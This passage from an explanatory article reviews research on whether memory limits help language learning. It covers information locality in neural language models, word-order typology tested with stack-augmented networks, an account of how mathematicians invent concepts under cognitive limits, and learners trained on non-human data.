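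In one simulation, the meanings were the results of three coin flips, and each language gave the eight possible results their own three-letter strings. E was lowest only in languages that used one letter for each coin. When two coins nearly always agreed, the language with the lowest E used a two-letter "word" for that pair. By the same reasoning, "cat" is a single word because a cat's features, such as being furry and being a mammal, tend to occur together. The number of cats has little to do with those features, so English marks it separately with "-s". A second simulation scrambled the letters of two-word messages in every possible way, and E was lowest when each word stayed in one piece.

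Futrell and Hahn then compared real languages with altered versions. In all 61 languages they tested, the sounds of real words had a lower E than scrambled ones. This is a weak test, though, and Latin did not clearly pass the equivalent test for noun endings. A more demanding test compared the possible word orders in phrases such as "the three cute cats". Orders with a lower E tended to be more common across unrelated groups of languages (correlation −0.69). Saarland University (2025), where Hahn works, gives the German equivalent of "green five the cars" as an order that breaks the chain of predictions.

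These results show that languages look adapted to small memories, but they don't show how languages came to be that way. They are consistent with the idea that Thamma and Heilbron's fading memory helped because most grammatical links are short.

Ordinary networks seem to have some of this preference already. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, reordered the words of about 200,000 English sentences by fixed, reversible rules. Such rules leave the total information in a sentence unchanged but can make the last few words a poorer guide to the next one. Reversing the sentences hardly affected how well those words predicted the next, while thorough shuffling made prediction much worse. The researchers trained a transformer and a recurrent network on each of 124 versions. For each kind of network, the uncertainty of the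 next word given the previous three explained about 92 per cent of the variation in how well it learned. This held for the transformers even though their memory was not restricted. A built-in recency bias may therefore add less than it would if networks had no such preference, which would fit the modest size of Thamma and Heilbron's gains.

### Common and rare word orders

If human limits made some word orders common, a network with similar limits should learn those orders more easily than rare ones. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) tested this with 32 artificial languages in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*. The languages differed in five choices, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. All of them included sentences with crossed links, like the Swiss German pattern "We Hans the house helped paint",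 where "Hans" belongs with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". The networks were trained on sentences of three to eight words, then tested on longer and more complicated ones.

Some of the networks had a stack, a memory in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. The simpler kind of stack blends all the possible sequences of additions and removals, while the more powerful kind can keep them separate. A basic recurrent network with the simpler stack had the lowest average perplexity, 286, compared with 316 for an ordinary transformer. On all six of the harder tests, it also did better with word orders that are common in real languages. Transformers tended to do better with the rarer orders on the most complicated sentences. El-Naggar and colleagues take this as support for the less-is-more hypothesis, and link it to Mita and colleagues' finding that a growing memory helped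 transformers learn grammar.

The support is weaker than it first appears. The best network was limited only in comparison with the transformers and the powerful stacks. It had a stack, which gives a recurrent network more memory, and the same network without one did worse, with a perplexity of 383. The networks that predicted best also did not always match real languages best. Another type of recurrent network, the LSTM, had a perplexity of 482 with the simpler stack, yet its results matched the frequency of real word orders slightly better than the best network's did, with an average correlation over the harder tests of −0.56 against −0.51. (A negative correlation means lower perplexity on common orders.) The networks' scores also varied widely between runs, and El-Naggar and colleagues acknowledge that the powerful stacks may have done badly because they are hard to train.

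### Mathematics as another product of small memories

People may have fitted mathematics, as well as language, to their own limits. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that mathematicians invent new concepts when their limited minds get stuck. Searching through 4,096 ideas one at a time could take 4,096 steps. Someone who sorts the ideas into four groups, each of these into four smaller groups, and so on, reaches a single idea after six levels. Considering at most four options at each level takes no more than 24 steps and never requires holding more than four things in mind. The saving depends on sorting the ideas well enough that the person can tell which group to open.

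John Napier's logarithms, published in 1614, are one of Aenugu's examples. Napier complained of the tedium and errors of long multiplications, which logarithms turn into additions. To multiply 100 by 1,000, for instance, one adds their logarithms, 2 and 3, and looks up the number whose logarithm is 5. René Descartes similarly wrote of using the shortest possible symbols for geometrical relations in order to keep them in memory. Aenugu proposes that it pays to look for a new concept when

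cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < cost of carrying on without it.

Boredom and frustration would be signs that carrying on is no longer worth the effort. A concept that also helps with later problems can be worth more effort to discover.

Aenugu concedes that nobody has shown that boredom causes such inventions, and the account doesn't explain how mathematicians find new concepts once they start looking. It also relies on successful cases, so it can't show how often the same pressures produced nothing useful. Still, the examples make it plausible that mathematical notation suits small memories because people with small memories designed it.

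Aenugu goes further and suggests that AI systems may need human-like limits to come up with new concepts. Machines have solved famous open problems without such limits, but Aenugu distinguishes solving a problem from inventing an idea that others can reuse. The evidence includes an experiment by Phoebe Zeng, Griffiths and Brenden Lake, in which a GPT-2 model trained on language didn't come up with the concept of zero but quickly learned it from a few examples. GPT-2 is so old that this result tells us little about the strongest models of late 2026. The experiment also doesn't show that human-like limits would have prevented the failure.

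### Data that people did not make

Thamma and Heilbron, Madhyastha and Adamcova, and Mita and colleagues all trained their memory-limited transformers on human language, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefit disappears with other data. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (Jon-And and Michaud, 2024) describes a very different limited learner. It reads words without punctuation and decides, one word at a time, whether to add the new word to its current chunk or end the sentence there. It is rewarded for identifying a whole sentence correctly. Jon-And and Michaud found that it learned reusable chunks, and argue that its small memory lets grammar emerge by limiting the number of combinations it has to consider. But they deliberately tested it on invented languages with structures common in natural ones, so their results have the same limitation.

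Other kinds of limit have helped with data that owe less to human minds. In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks learned a rule of division before they had time to memorise the answers, and that rule doesn't depend on how much people can remember. Training on blurred photographs made networks more robust, although people didn't design most animals or landscapes to suit poor eyesight. The photographs are a less clear case than division, because people chose the categories and may have preferred ones they could tell apart in bad light.

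For memory, the closest test is a second experiment by Someya and colleagues. They built 225 simple machines at random, each of which moves between 16, 24 or 32 internal states and emits a symbol at each move. People didn't shape the output, but transformers and LSTMs again learned it better when the last few symbols predicted the next one well. The LSTMs, which keep only a fixed-size summary of the past, consistently learned it better than the transformers. This hints that a memory limit can help with data that people didn't make. However, the two designs differ in many other ways, and a fixed-size summary suits a machine with few states.

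A recency bias probably also helps with some data from outside human culture. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's more than last month's, so a forecaster who favours recent days will do well. Small memories may be one reason why the useful clues in a language lie close together, but data can have this property without them. A fading memory would then help with a random machine whose latest symbols are informative, and hurt with thoroughly shuffled English, even though people wrote the English. If so, sharing a limit with the makers of the data matters only because their limit can give the data a structure that suits the learner.
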